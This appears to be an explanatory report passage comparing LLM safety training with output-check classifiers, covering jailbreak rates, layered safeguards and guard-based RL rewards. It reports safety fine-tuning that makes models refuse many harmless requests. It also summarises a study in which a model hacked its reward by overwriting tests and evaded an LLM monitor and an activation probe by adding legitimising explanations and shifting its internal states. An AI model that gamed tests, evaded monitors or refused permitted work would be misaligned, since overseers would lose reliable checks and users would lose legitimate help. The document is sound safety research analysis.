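Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between the pairs that didn't include the guard model. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. The overlap therefore doesn't show that particular safeguards share a weakness, and 71% of it disappeared after accounting for the difficulty of each request. Because the attacker used different prompts against each safeguard, these correlations can't be used directly in the formula above.

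Safety training could also plausibly cause some of a guard's mistakes. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that guard training data often comes from safety-trained models, and that responses with refusal wording are almost always labelled harmless. A guard trained on this data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. If a model's safety training fails and it apologises but still gives harmful help, the apology makes such a guard more likely to miss the harm.

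Anthropic's test avoids part of this problem because it measures how often the classifiers miss attacks that have already got past training. In that test, 86% of attacks got past training, and the classifiers missed 5.1% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that get past both defenses, whether or not the failures are independent. But the 5.1% applies only to that model and those attacks. A better-trained model would let through fewer attacks, and the classifiers might miss a larger share of them.

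### Practical differences

| | Safety training | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Retrain the model and test it again | Retrain a separate classifier or edit its policy |
| Running cost | Little or none, apart from reasoning about policy | About 1% to 24% in Anthropic's systems |
| Nuance | Can produce a partial answer or an alternative | Usually passes or fails a draft |
| Narrow fields | Caution can spread to other topics | Can have its own rules and threshold |
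| Ordinary answers | Can change any answer | Changes only the answers it flags |
| Downloaded models | Stays in the weights unless someone removes it | The user can leave it out |

An output check is usually quicker to update than a model's safety training. For example, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks. Kwon and colleagues describe training-based methods as potentially costly, specific to one model and hard to adapt to different uses. A developer who retrains a model also has to make sure its programming or medical answers haven't become worse.

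Safety training can make a model too cautious. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on difficult attacks. The success rate on one set of jailbreaks fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but refusals of plain harmless requests rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. The model also refused about 80% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from about 20%. Safe-completion training shows that developers can avoid this effect, but they have to reward helpfulness as well as safety.

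A badly calibrated check blocks harmless answers, as Fable 5's biology classifier did at launch, but the developer can loosen it without changing the model. This makes a check easier to control than safety training for a narrow subject such as chemical weapons. When the best response depends on tone and detail, as with a family dispute or a medical worry, a pass-or-fail check is much less useful than training the model to answer well.

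### Models that anyone can download

Users can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A developer can publish a guard model alongside it, but someone who wants harmful answers can leave the guard off. A school or company that runs the model for other people can still benefit from a check, because its users don't control the software.

Safety training is stored in the model's weights, so it protects against casual misuse even without a guard. But users can fine-tune the model, which can weaken its refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses a stress test with only ten harmful training examples, because damage from so few would mean that refusals rest on something fragile. It also tests fine-tuning on harmless data for mathematics, medicine and general instructions, because a developer could weaken a model's safety by accident.

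RefusalGuard is a fine-tuning method that is meant to preserve a model's refusals. It could help a hospital that wants to adapt a model safely, but a malicious user would choose a different method.

Guard models may have the same weakness. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tests WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard after fine-tuning them on 2,000 ordinary instructions, as a company with no harmful intent might do to adapt a guard. A company that adapts both its model and its guard should therefore retest both.

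### Can a check help to train the model?

Developers can use the verdicts of an output check to train a model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using such verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Constitutional AI did something similar by training a model on its own revised answers.

In the first version, an answer earned 1 if the guard judged it safe and 0 otherwise. The second version also used a helpfulness score and penalised refusals, though less than unsafe answers. Two other models then judged the answers to new, mostly harmful prompts. These results are for the model answering without written reasoning.

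| Training | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Reward from the guard only | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Reward for safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

With only the guard's reward, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. Adding the second reward made the model much safer and reduced refusals, but its score on a graduate-level science test fell from 55.9% to 51.2% when it reasoned before answering.

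The two judges' estimates of the remaining harm differ. WildGuard classified 1.9% of the final answers as unsafe and Qwen3-235B classified 13.5%, a sevenfold difference. Before training, the ratio was only about 1.5. The model may have learned to write harmful answers that guard models miss, or Qwen3-235B may be stricter about the borderline answers that remained. People would need to read the disputed answers to find out.

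Training a model on a check's verdicts can also make the check less useful. Suppose the model writes 100 harmful drafts, and the check catches 90 and misses ten. If training removes exactly the 90 that the check catches, the model still writes the other ten, and the check still misses them. Users get better answers because the system blocks less, but just as much harm gets through. Fewer than ten harmful drafts will get through if the model learns a more general lesson, and more than ten if it learns to evade the check.

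*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found evidence that models can evade checks used during training. It studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In one task, Qwen3-4B could pass a programming test by overwriting it. A check penalised answers that seemed to do this, but in most training runs the model ended up cheating anyway.

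When the check was a language model, cheating answers more often included explanations that made them look legitimate, and the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. When the check was an activation probe, the model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, then changed its internal states so that the probe no longer detected the cheating. In systems like Anthropic's, training a model against a probe could therefore make that probe less effective as a safeguard when the model is in use.

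Wong and colleagues also simulated checks that made random mistakes. Simulated checks with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real checks of the same or higher accuracy, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to exploit. A check's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

One improved design, a probe trained on examples of the same kind of cheating, prevented it when the runs that supplied the training data were repeated, with no sign of evasion. In new runs the probe still suppressed cheating, but the model's internal states shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. In two other tasks, medical advice and writing biographies, some of the improved designs reduced reward hacking to its level before training.

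These experiments involved cheating on tasks rather than harmful content, and the model had a strong incentive to cheat. Safety training can create a similar incentive if it also rewards helpfulness, since a harmful answer that the safety judge misses may score highly. Safe-completion training relied on such a judge, yet human reviewers who hadn't seen the policy found the resulting answers at least as safe. So training a model on a check's verdicts doesn't always teach it to evade the check, at least not enough to cancel out the benefit.

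A developer can reduce the risk that a model learns to get past a check by using one check for training and a different one in the product. If the two make different mistakes, the second can catch answers that the model learned to get past the first. People should also review some of the answers that both checks pass, because a drop in flags could mean that the model has become safer or better at avoiding detection.

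### Which should developers rely on?

Relying mainly on training makes the most sense for everyday requests. Training covers every subject, can lead the model to give a useful answer where a filter would block the response, and stays in effect when people download the model. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that it is also improving. The theoretical argument by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggests that no filter weaker than the model can replace the model's own judgement.

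A check has the advantage over training when the harm is severe, the subject is narrow and the company controls the system. The check can have its own threshold, the company can update it quickly, and in Anthropic's test, a check stopped most attacks that defeated training. Relying on a check alone would be a poor choice, because every mistake it made would reach the user, and it would have to cover every kind of harm that training now handles.

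Using both output checks and safety training makes sense for most hosted models. If a check missed 5% of the attacks that got past training in OpenAI's tests, it would reduce successful attacks from 41% to about 2% on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and from 8.5% to about 0.4% on Astra. The 0.4% figure is probably too optimistic, because the attacks that still work on Astra may also be harder for a check to catch. Better training leaves fewer attacks for a check to stop, but for weapons or serious hacking, even a small reduction in successful attacks may justify adding a check.

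More layers can also block more harmless answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards separately and estimated from the results that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests. When they tested the full stack, it refused 83%. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, it also let through more attacks than expected from the separate results. A developer who adds a check to a trained model therefore needs to test the two together, on harmless requests as well as attacks.
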